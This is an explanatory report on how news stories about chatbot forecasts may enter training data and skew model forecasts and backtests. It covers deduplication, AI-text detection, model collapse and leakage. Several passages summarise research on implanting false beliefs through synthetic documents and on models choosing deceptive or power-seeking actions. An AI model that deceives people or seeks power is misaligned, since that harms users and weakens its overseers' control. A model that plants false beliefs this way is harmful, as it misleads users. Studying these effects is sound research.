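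Whether a page enters training data can depend more on its layout than on what the article says. FineWeb, a public corpus made by the AI company Hugging Face, leaves out a page if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Cryptonews' *ChatGPT Predicts the Price of XRP, Pi Coin, and Dogecoin*, an earlier story in the same series, appears twice in full on one page of the data site CryptoRank. FineWeb's filter would reject that page unless the text extraction program dropped the second copy. Repeated disclosures make up roughly a tenth of the text on the Cryptonewz page, so the filter might or might not reject it.

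Many developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web pages for OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, were the top 10% of a larger filtered collection. The filtering that produced FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, removed 92% of the original text and reduced the share of business, finance and entertainment pages. Such filters would probably remove most price stories, but might keep one that explained how markets work.

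The examples that developers use to train a classifier could also lead it to favour some of these stories. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and UltraChat, a set of dialogues that ChatGPT generated. The classifier may therefore give higher scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answer. A story that quotes a long, well-organised reply might score higher, but nobody has tested this.

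### Which copies the developers remove

The simplest way to find duplicates is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each document's text and look for matches. This catches only exact copies. UAB Online added a line with a date and the words "Crypto News", and Cryptonewz has a subheading that UAB Online lacks. Either difference changes the hash.

Developers use a method called MinHash to find near copies. FineWeb's version lists every run of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of different runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two combined. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the program uses a function to turn each run into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals s.

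FineWeb repeats this with 112 functions, arranged in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of a match in one group is s⁸, so the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an online report on the corpus of the same name, gives the probability that its deduplication method will identify two documents as duplicates as 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85.

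Better text extraction removes menus and also makes duplicates easier to detect. Suppose two copies of the XRP story share 900 five-word sequences, and menus and other surrounding text on one page add 300 more. Their similarity is 900/1,200, or 0.75, so the program has a 77% chance of identifying them as duplicates. If better extraction cuts the extra sequences to 50, the similarity rises to about 0.95 and the program will almost certainly identify them.

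When the program finds a group of copies, it keeps one. FineWeb keeps one at random, while Olmo 3 keeps the one with the latest crawl date. The remaining text may therefore come from a site that copied the story rather than from the original publisher. Under Olmo 3's rule, a December crawl of the Cryptonewz page would replace a September crawl of the original.

FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a story that stays online can appear once in every crawl that fetches it. Hugging Face first tried removing duplicates across all the crawls, but this barely improved the models it trained. In one old crawl, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Ordinary pages tend to appear in many crawls, so removing repeats can leave an old crawl with mostly junk.

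Neither method would remove a series of stories written to the same plan. In July 2025, Cryptonews reported a ChatGPT prediction that XRP could reach $20 by the end of the year, and by September the predicted price was $30. Both stories mention a United Nations agency's praise for XRP and a 2023 court ruling, then promote a presale coin, but their sentences differ. Even if the two stories shared 30% of their five-word runs, the formula gives less than one chance in 1,000 of a match. The CryptoRank page links to two more stories with nearly the same headline, one of which names Perplexity instead of ChatGPT. A corpus could include all of them as separate articles, along with any version reworded by another site.

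### Weighting what is left

Developers give some surviving pages more weight than others. For Olmo 3, they sorted web pages into 24 topics and trained many small models on different mixtures to see which topics helped most on their tests. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, they repeated the pages with the highest quality scores and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. In one example from the paper, they discarded the bottom 40% and used the top 5% seven times.

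A prediction story could thus be removed at this stage or end up as seven copies. A price story that ends with a sales pitch seems likely to score lower than a careful newspaper feature about asking chatbots to predict an election. This is a guess based on the developers' method, since nobody has published scores for either kind of story.

Olmo 3's main collection of web pages also stops at 31 December 2024. It can't contain the Cryptonews stories from 2025, but it could contain NDTV's rhyming prophecy about the 2024 American election.

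### Why a detector may pass a prediction story

Developers who worry about training on chatbots' output might look for it with an AI-text detector such as Pangram. But these detectors classify text only by how it is written, so they would probably not flag a story that a reporter wrote about a chatbot's prediction.

| Page | Likely result from a detector | Likely result of removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
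| A person's article that quotes or paraphrases a chatbot | Human-written | Stays |
| An article written entirely by a model | AI-written, with some misses | Stays |
| A copy of either on another site | Usually the same as the original | One version stays |

A long quotation from a chatbot could change the first result, because Pangram labels a document "mixed" when it classifies some passages as human-written and others as AI-written. But detectors do worst on short texts, and many stories quote only a sentence or two. BBC Sport's column printed only Copilot's predicted scores, which have no writing style to detect.

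Detectors also give conflicting results on texts that people write with help from language models. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 such texts in English, in which language models had typically written 77% of the words. An open version of Pangram flagged 94% of the texts, while Binoculars flagged 34%. The chatbot's share of the words is probably much smaller in a typical prediction story.

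### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of machine-written text therefore don't count prediction stories, but they show how much model output a crawler now collects. The highest well-known figure comes from the marketing firm Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that 50% of newly published articles are primarily AI-generated. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at about half since early 2025. Graphite used three detectors and counted an article only if they judged most of its text to be AI-written or AI-assisted, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

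Visokay and colleagues got a lower figure because they measured the share of all pages in a crawl, including old ones, that contained AI-written or AI-edited text. From a sample of 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026, they estimated the share at about 24% in August 2026, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. It had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

They also corrected for the detectors' mistakes, which can be large on real web pages. The open version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing model-written text, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Site templates seem to have set it off. In its simplest form, the correction is

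true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 27% of English pages, and it flags 4.5% of human-written pages and 72.5% of AI-written ones, the true AI-written share is (27 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, which combined two detectors and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. Pew Research Center ran the same open detector on almost half a million English pages but reported the flagged share without such a correction, according to Visokay's team.

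| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| Sites ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Government sites ending in .gov | 5.8% |

Prediction stories appear both on large sites such as the BBC and on small cryptocurrency pages. The small sites have more AI text, so a story there is more likely to be entirely machine-written, but this doesn't show how many such stories there are.

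*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, for a total of about 9%, or roughly 17,000 articles. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's developer, but an outside study had put the detector's false alarm rate at 0.08%. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged only about 150 articles even if people had written all of them.

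The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues also checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Prediction stories, by contrast, usually name the chatbot.

### Counting telltale phrases

A cruder measure is the frequency of words and phrases that chatbots overuse. For each FineWeb crawl, Hugging Face counted "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". Their combined frequency was roughly constant until the spring 2023 crawl, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

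People use these phrases too, and much chatbot text contains none of them, so the count can show a trend but not how much of the text came from chatbots. It would also miss many prediction stories. Neither of the two Cryptonews stories contains any of the seven phrases, although both rely on ChatGPT throughout.

Hugging Face also checked whether the newer crawls made worse training material. It trained two small models on text from each of the 96 crawls and tested them on general knowledge and reasoning. Models trained on the latest crawls did well, and it concluded that the extra AI text didn't seem to do drastic harm. It warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs. The tests didn't include forecasting, so they don't measure how old predictions affect a model's forecasts.

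### How to count the stories themselves

Nobody appears to have published a count of phrases such as "ChatGPT predicts" in a training corpus, though the tools to make one are free. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine that finds every exact occurrence of a phrase in terabytes of web text, usually within seconds. The researchers built it partly to find test questions that had leaked into web crawls. The engine's guide for programmers, *API Endpoint*, lists seven Common Crawl crawls from January to July 2025 that anyone can search.

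The raw number of matches would be misleading because the search is case-sensitive and counts occurrences rather than pages. CryptoRank's page for the July story contains "ChatGPT Predicts" 14 times and "ChatGPT predicts" 10 times, counting the two copies of the article on the page and the links to related stories. If the crawl stored the page in full, it would add 24 matches to the combined total.

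A researcher would therefore retrieve the matching pages, count each page once and read a random sample. The sample has to come from the list of pages, because a random draw from the list of matches would be 24 times as likely to pick the CryptoRank page as a page with one match. Suppose 120 of 200 sampled pages turn out to be prediction stories. The estimated share is 60%, with a standard error of

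√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

and multiplying the share by the number of matching pages gives an estimate for the whole crawl. The other pages might explain that ChatGPT predicts the next word in a sentence. The July 2025 crawl has about 2.4 billion documents, so even 24,000 prediction stories would be only one document in 100,000. They could still be a large share of the pages about XRP's future price.

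The count would be too low, because many stories use other words. It would miss GOBankingRates' "AI Predicts This Crypto To Reach $10 in 2025", BBC Sport's "AI's prediction", and the Norwegian report on the World Cup. Adding more chatbots, verbs and languages would catch more stories but leave more pages to check.

### From a crawl to a named model

A count like this would show only that the stories were in a crawl. To find out how many would pass the filters, a researcher could run the matching pages through FineWeb's code, which Hugging Face has published. That would take some computing but no model training. The step that removes duplicates would also need the rest of the crawl, because it finds copies by comparing pages with each other.

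Researchers can search the training data of some open models directly. *API Endpoint*, the guide to an older version of the search engine infini-gram, lists the data behind two sizes of OLMo 2. This version searches by token, so a capital letter or a space before a word can change the result. *Counting Clues* (2025) used it to count medical terms and combined six variants of each.

A search of OLMo 2's data for these stories would probably find very few, because most of its web pages come from a collection called DCLM, which stops at the end of 2022, about a month after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 crawls are recent enough to contain many prediction stories, but they are raw web pages, not the training data of a named model. Olmo 3's published corpus would be a better place to look because it runs to the end of 2024.

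A phrase search can miss a story that has reached the model. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a corpus that includes pages reworded by a language model. A reworded story might keep the $30 forecast but drop the words "ChatGPT predicts".

Outsiders can't do any of this for the chatbots named in most of these stories. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and Penedo and colleagues write that companies often treat their methods for selecting training data as trade secrets. Meta lets anyone download Llama 3 but did not release its training data with it.

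Researchers also use membership inference methods, which try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. *OLMo-Detect* tests these methods on models whose training data is public, so researchers can check the results. Copied news stories are hard to test for because a positive result for the XRP article could come from training on the Cryptonews page, the UAB Online copy, or another story in the same series.

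## What recycled forecasts could do to a model

If prediction stories get into training data, they could make a model's answers less varied or lead it to treat a repeated forecast as fact. They could also teach it to forecast in the style of a headline, or to act the way chatbots act in the stories. Researchers have tested related effects with other kinds of text, but no one seems to have published an experiment that involved training a model on chatbot prediction stories.

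### Loss of variety

When models learn from other models' output, they can lose accuracy or variety over successive generations, which researchers call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave a small language model further training on Wikipedia text. They then had the model generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next generation on that replacement, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

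Rare answers disappear first. Suppose 100 articles each report a chatbot's pick for the World Cup, and the chatbot picks Morocco 1% of the time. The chance that no article mentions Morocco is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model that learned only from those articles would never pick Morocco, and neither would its successors. Shumailov and colleagues show that this process eventually leaves a single answer, and that each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original share. If the chatbot picked Spain 60% of the time, there is a 60% chance that later models end up picking only Spain.

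Reporters' choices about which forecasts to print could speed this up for prices. In the earlier invented bitcoin example, reporters printed the highest of five answers, so the printed figures were higher than the chatbot's usual answers and closer together. If each new model learned only from its predecessor's printed forecasts, and its own answers again followed a bell curve, those answers would be higher and closer together than its predecessor's.

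| Model | Average forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $100,000 | $15,000 |
| Second | $117,400 | $10,000 |
| Third | $129,100 | $6,700 |
| Fourth | $136,900 | $4,500 |
| Eventually | $152,700 | close to zero |

After enough rounds, every model would give almost the same answer, which would be more than 50% too high if the correct figure was $100,000. But this assumes that developers throw away all other text about bitcoin in each round.

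Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much that assumption matters. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors grew from one model to the next. When the researchers added the new stories to the existing ones, errors stayed level or fell. (The original stories weren't human writing either, since they came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

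They also worked out the difference mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If new data replace old data, each round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, round i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first round, and

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

so the total never reaches twice the first round's error.

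The web is more like the second case, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. Training a model doesn't remove existing data from the web, and developers have been using more data and filtering it better. The researchers therefore argue that catastrophic collapse is unlikely, though two of the four had also worked on the experiments with children's stories. They still expect models to lose some rare content and say that nobody knows how much. Gerstgrasser's team saw a hint of this loss in image models, which stopped drawing details such as glasses on faces even when the data accumulated.

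Other researchers are more worried. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of model-written data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues' proof is about whether errors keep shrinking as the amount of data increases. If a model's errors levelled off, that would count as collapse under the second definition but not the first. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses another test, comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of natural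 data. The experiments don't settle the matter either, and Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe them as fragmented in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*.

Prediction stories are too small a part of the web to cause general collapse by themselves. The risk is greater for narrow topics. *Position* (2026), a paper about languages with little text online, points out that generated content can more easily overwhelm a small body of real text. A little-known cryptocurrency might have the same problem if most pages about its future price are prediction stories. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that models become more fragile when their synthetic data come from only a few sources, which could apply to a coin that only one or two sites cover.

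### Belief in a repeated claim

Training can also make a model treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented a false claim as fact. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the documents. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The trained models generally applied the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also tended to defend the claims when another model argued against them, unless the claims were obviously absurd.

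The researchers tried between 500 and 40,000 documents per claim, and the false belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. Plausible claims needed fewer documents than absurd ones. Claims about events after the training cutoff worked well because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them, and the same is true of a forecast until its date arrives.

But the false documents made up half of the text in the main experiments, and prediction stories are a far smaller share of a real corpus. At about 500 tokens each, 10,000 documents come to 5 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, so those documents would make up one in every three million tokens. The experiments don't show whether a model would learn a claim that rare.

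The false documents were also consistent with each other, which Slocum and colleagues found made the training more effective, as did clearly repeating the claim. Prediction stories often conflict. For example, chatbots' published forecasts for XRP's price at the end of 2025 included $8.50, $20 and $30.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied how models handle contradictions. Each mathematics problem in the experiment appeared twice in the training text, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how a model divided its probability between the right answer and the possible wrong ones. A model that copied the frequencies in the training text would give the right answer a probability of 50%.

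When the wrong answers followed no pattern, the right answer got 59% in the largest of the four main models, and the smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong answers all followed the same false rule, the right answer got no more than 50% at any size. In a later test on models of up to 3 billion parameters, a false rule could do more damage if the model could learn which problems it applied to.

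If forecasts work similarly, XRP targets scattered between $3.50 and $30 might partly cancel out, but a shared upward bias would not. The comparison is loose because a model can learn to solve mathematics problems but can't work out next year's price of XRP.

A user who doubts a chatbot's forecast, such as a price target, might also find it harder to change the chatbot's answer if the model learned the forecast in training than if it retrieved it from the web. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that, when challenged repeatedly, models gave up false facts from their prompts more readily than facts they had learned from 10,000 documents each.

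### Whether the source, date and qualifiers survive

A news story that accurately reports a chatbot's prediction differs from these false documents because its main claim is true. ChatGPT did predict that XRP could reach $30 by the end of 2025, though that was far too high. A model that learned the whole claim would learn something true about ChatGPT. The problem arises if the model links XRP to $30 but loses "ChatGPT predicts", "could" or "2025".

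Models can learn to treat sources differently, at least in artificial tests. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) used two meaningless strings of letters as labels. Statements with one label always agreed with the rest of the training text, while statements with the other never did. When the model then trained on new statements, it absorbed more of those with the reliable label. The difference was small, and the model had also absorbed some of the false statements.

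In one of the team's tests, however, the model did best on statements with a label it had never seen before, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the trained models accepted the claims about equally in each case.

These results may not conflict, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model direct evidence of which label to trust, whereas Slocum and colleagues only changed the names. This suggests that a model could learn to discount claims that follow "ChatGPT predicts", but only if its training text also included enough reports of how the predictions turned out. A site that publishes forecasts and never reports their outcomes doesn't provide that evidence.

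A model may not learn when a forecast was made. Standard training mixes text from all periods indiscriminately, according to *TiMoE* (2025), which proposes training separate parts of a model on separate periods. A model can still learn a date that appears in the text, but a story may say only "by the end of the year", and the program that extracts the text may remove the date line that gives the year. The model would then have no direct way to tell that the forecast has expired.

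Developers could keep more information about where documents came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each page's web address to the start of its text, which helps the model group documents by source. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every document an identifier and trains the model to name the document behind an answer. Neither method labels a page as containing a chatbot's guess, but the address of a site that publishes many price targets might become a useful warning.

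There is less evidence about qualifiers such as "could". In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 expressions of certainty or doubt, such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's", to questions for language models. The choice of expression greatly affected accuracy. In a widely used training dataset, expressions of doubt tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer sites and expressions of certainty in questions, which suggests that the models' responses reflected how people use these phrases rather than the models' own confidence. But the experiment changed the prompts, not the training text, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on "XRP could reach $30" a thousand times would retain the "could".

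### Learning to forecast like a headline

A model can learn the style of a forecast without learning the forecast. Two XRP stories may predict different prices in the same format, with one round figure, a deadline, a few reasons for optimism and no probability. The conflicting prices may partly cancel out in training, but the shared format would remain. A model trained on many such stories might therefore give a round, optimistic target when asked about a different coin.

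Slocum and colleagues saw a related spillover when they trained models on a narrow set of documents asserting a false claim. At first, the models tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text and put a tag at the start of each false document. In a real corpus, the ratio of ordinary text to prediction stories is far higher, so any spillover should be much weaker.

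Developers also change style more deliberately than anything else when they turn a language model into a chatbot. If raters prefer a clear number, or if developers reward the model for giving ranges, that probably influences its forecasts more than a few thousand news stories do. Reporters also influence the style when they ask for a single closing price. A bold answer is therefore not evidence that the model learned from earlier prediction stories.

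### Learning from stories about AI

Prediction stories also describe how chatbots behave. In most of them, someone asks a chatbot to predict a price or a winner, and it gives an answer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up behaviour from descriptions of AI in its training text. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, told each one that it was an AI assistant, and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In each scenario, one action was misaligned, meaning something the AI's developers wouldn't want it to do, such as deceive people or seek power.

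For two of the versions, the researchers added made-up documents about AI systems facing similar choices. These documents accounted for about 1% of the training text. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each version chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
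| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect than the stories of bad behaviour, and only the effect of the good stories carried over to other scenarios. That effect also lasted through the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. After that training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on stories of misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so bad examples in the training text don't always make the finished chatbot worse.

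By analogy, a model that reads many stories in which ChatGPT confidently names a price might learn that AI assistants do this. That is speculative, because choosing between two described actions is quite different from forecasting a price. In the earlier web crawl example, prediction stories also made up a much smaller share of the text, about a thousandth of the share that Tice and colleagues used. They ran each version only once, and their models were far less capable than current chatbots.

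A model could also learn caution from some of these stories. ChatGPT told Newsweek that the 2024 election was too close to call, and Claude refused to give CoinJar a price. If the results for good behaviour also apply to forecasting, publishing more stories in which a chatbot gives a probability and a range might help more than filtering out the ones with bold targets.

### A simple model of the loop

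These effects would matter more if they built up over time. A simple equation can show when that would happen:

next forecast = (1 − w)e + w(previous forecast) + s

Here e is the estimate a chatbot would make from independent evidence, such as the current price or team news, w is the weight it gives to earlier chatbot forecasts, and s is the slant reporters add through the prompt and their choice of answer. The earlier example of chatbots with web search fits this equation, with w = 0.3 and s = $17,400.

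If w is below 1 and nothing else changes, the forecasts eventually stop moving. The next forecast then equals the previous one, so both can be called F:

F = (1 − w)e + wF + s

F = e + s/(1 − w)

The loop therefore multiplies the slant by 1/(1 − w). The table also shows how many rounds the slant takes to reach at least 90% of its final size, starting from an unslanted forecast of e.

| w | Slant multiplied by | A $10,000 slant becomes | Rounds to 90% |
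|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | $11,100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $20,000 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $100,000 | 22 |

A round can take less than a day if a chatbot finds the previous story through web search. A round through training takes as long as developers need to collect the story and release a new model. If that were a year, a loop with w at 0.9 would take 22 years to get 90% of the way. Bitcoin's price and the models would be very different by then.

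If w were 1, new evidence would have no effect and the forecast would rise by s every round without limit. Even if the slant averaged zero, the forecast could drift because random errors would add up. Schaeffer and colleagues point out a similar drift in one of the best-known mathematical examples of model collapse. The model's answers become less varied, but its error grows because their average drifts away from the truth. When w is below 1, independent evidence keeps pulling the average back.

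The equation treats s as fixed, but it could change. If a chatbot's answers became less varied, s would shrink because printing the highest of five would add less each time, as in the table of bitcoin models. Reporters could also make s larger by writing more leading prompts to get a more striking answer.

Nobody has measured w for chatbot forecasts, and it may be close to zero. To estimate the part that comes from training, a researcher could train two copies of an open model on text that is identical except for the forecasts in a realistic number of XRP stories. Suppose those forecasts averaged $10 for one copy and $30 for the other, and the two models' own forecasts then differed by $0.40. Then w would be 0.40/20, or 0.02, and the loop would enlarge the slant by only 2%.

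### What keeps the loop weak

Olmo 3 came out in 2025, so every forecast for 2024 in its training text was already out of date. A chatbot has little use for a 2024 price target when answering a question about 2027, provided it can identify the target's year. Predictions for a distant year, such as 2030, have more time to enter training data and influence later forecasts.

Prediction stories also compete with a much larger amount of other text. For a World Cup match, a model's training data may include thousands of reports on the teams and their players, along with articles containing people's own predictions. There may be very little independent text about a new token, so w could be higher. The token's promoters may have written much of what exists, in which case e would be slanted too.

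Training on questions with known outcomes would also weaken the loop. If copying old chatbot forecasts makes a model's answers worse, the model should learn to give those forecasts less weight, which lowers w. This would work best on questions similar to the training questions, and probably less well for a small coin that the training never covered. It would not stop a reporter from asking a chatbot five times and printing the highest answer, so much of s would remain.

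Finally, a chatbot can look up current information, and plain models on ForecastBench did much better when they had a recent market price. In the equation, looking up a price improves e and probably lowers w, because a model with good evidence relies less on old predictions. But a web search can also return a new prediction story, which could raise w.

### What would harm calibration

A loss of variety doesn't necessarily harm calibration. Suppose a chatbot used to pick several teams to win the World Cup and now always picks Spain. If it still gives Spain a 15% chance, and teams it gives a 15% chance still win about 15% of the time, its calibration hasn't changed.

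Less variation between runs can even improve a chatbot's Brier score, a measure of forecast error on which lower is better. If its probabilities for an event average the true chance but vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, eliminating that variation without changing the average would lower its expected score by 0.1², or 0.01.

The harm comes when a model's stated uncertainty shrinks but the real uncertainty doesn't. Suppose the standard deviation of $15,000 in the bitcoin example matched the real uncertainty about the price, and the second model based an 80% range on its standard deviation of $10,000. If the range were still centred on $100,000, it would contain the actual price only about 61% of the time. If it were centred on the second model's average of $117,400, that would fall to about 36%.

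Slanted probabilities are also harmful, and the penalty grows with the square of the slant. A forecast that is 5 percentage points too high adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score. If w is 0.5, the feedback loop doubles the slant to 10 points, which quadruples the penalty to 0.01.

Old forecasts can make a chatbot underconfident even if they had no slant. Suppose a team's chance of winning was 50% last week, but an opponent's injury has since raised it to 90%. A chatbot that gives last week's forecast a weight of 0.3 would say

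0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

and teams in that situation would win 90% of the time. The forecast was right when someone published it, but the chatbot shouldn't still be using it.

Copying a well-calibrated, current forecast doesn't harm a model's calibration. A chatbot that repeated good bookmakers' odds would be about as well calibrated as the odds, even if it added no information of its own. But if the stories taught it to predict only a winner or a price, without a probability, nobody could check its calibration.

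## How the stories interfere with tests of forecasting

The surest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait. But the wait can last months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model, so researchers often use backtesting. They give the model only information from before a chosen past date and ask it to predict later events whose outcomes are already known. This produces scores immediately, but they measure forecasting only if no information from after the chosen date reaches the model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that such information can get in through the evidence supplied with the question or through the model's training data.

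### One page, before and after a final

Suppose United play City in a cup final on a Sunday, and the Friday before, a site publishes "ChatGPT predicts United will win 2–1". A year later, a researcher backtests another model on the match, using a web search limited to pages dated before that Sunday. The original story is fair evidence, because anyone forecasting on the Saturday could have read it. But on Sunday night the site added "Update: City won 3–0" without changing the page's date, so the search still returns the page and the model can read the result.

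A model that gives United a 60% chance gets a Brier score of 0.36 when City win. If it reads the update and answers 1%, it scores 0.0001 but is no better at forecasting.

The researcher could discard every page that mentions the result, but this can also distort the test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the original version of such a page may have suggested the wrong result. Discarding the updated story removes a mistaken forecast that was online on the Saturday, so the model may score better than it would have at the time.

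Price targets can reveal the answer even without a web page. A backtest built in December 2026 from settled questions could include "Will XRP reach $30 before 2030?" only if XRP had already reached $30, because nobody could settle the question as "no" until 2030. A model that detects it is taking a backtest could therefore infer that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial to answer for a similar reason.

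### What date filters miss

The search engines Google and DuckDuckGo let users limit a search to pages from before a given date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on about 390 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They set the limit to the day each question opened, then had a language model check some 73,000 pages for information from after that day.

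| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

They also measured how leaks affected forecasts on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model's average Brier score was 0.242 when it saw only clean pages and 0.108 when it saw the pages with major leaks. An ordinary backtest would show a smaller effect, since it also includes questions whose answers didn't leak. If the answers to 41% of questions leaked and the model used them perfectly, a score of 0.24 would fall to about 0.14.

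Some pages leaked later information because their owners had kept updating them. Others leaked it through new material beside an unchanged article. A 2016 article about North Korea, for example, had a list of related stories that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. The same could happen to Friday's cup final story if the site later showed the headline "City lift the cup" next to it. Leaks were more common with older cutoffs, presumably because the pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

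Search rankings can leak information about later events even if every page is unchanged and correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Yamal" with results limited to the first half of 2022. The top five results included a discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer little known outside a Barcelona fan forum. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. The researchers suspect that later events influenced these rankings but can't prove it.

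A news story about a chatbot forecast may attract more links if the forecast comes true, so a search engine might later rank it higher. A model using that search engine in a backtest would then retrieve a more accurate set of old forecasts than anyone could have found at the time. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Why models can't forget on request

Closing off the web doesn't help if the model learned the result in training. Some researchers have tried telling the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Of the questions, 201 resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 resolved after every model's cutoff.

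If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, because human forecasters had found the two groups almost equally hard (Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243). But the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in the models' scores. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that it wasn't supposed to use.

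Most leaks were harder to spot. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 compared with 0.064), even though their written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so researchers can't rule out a leak by reading a model's explanation.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs provided another check. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. Their scores were much closer on questions settled after both cutoffs.

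### Scores before and after the cutoff

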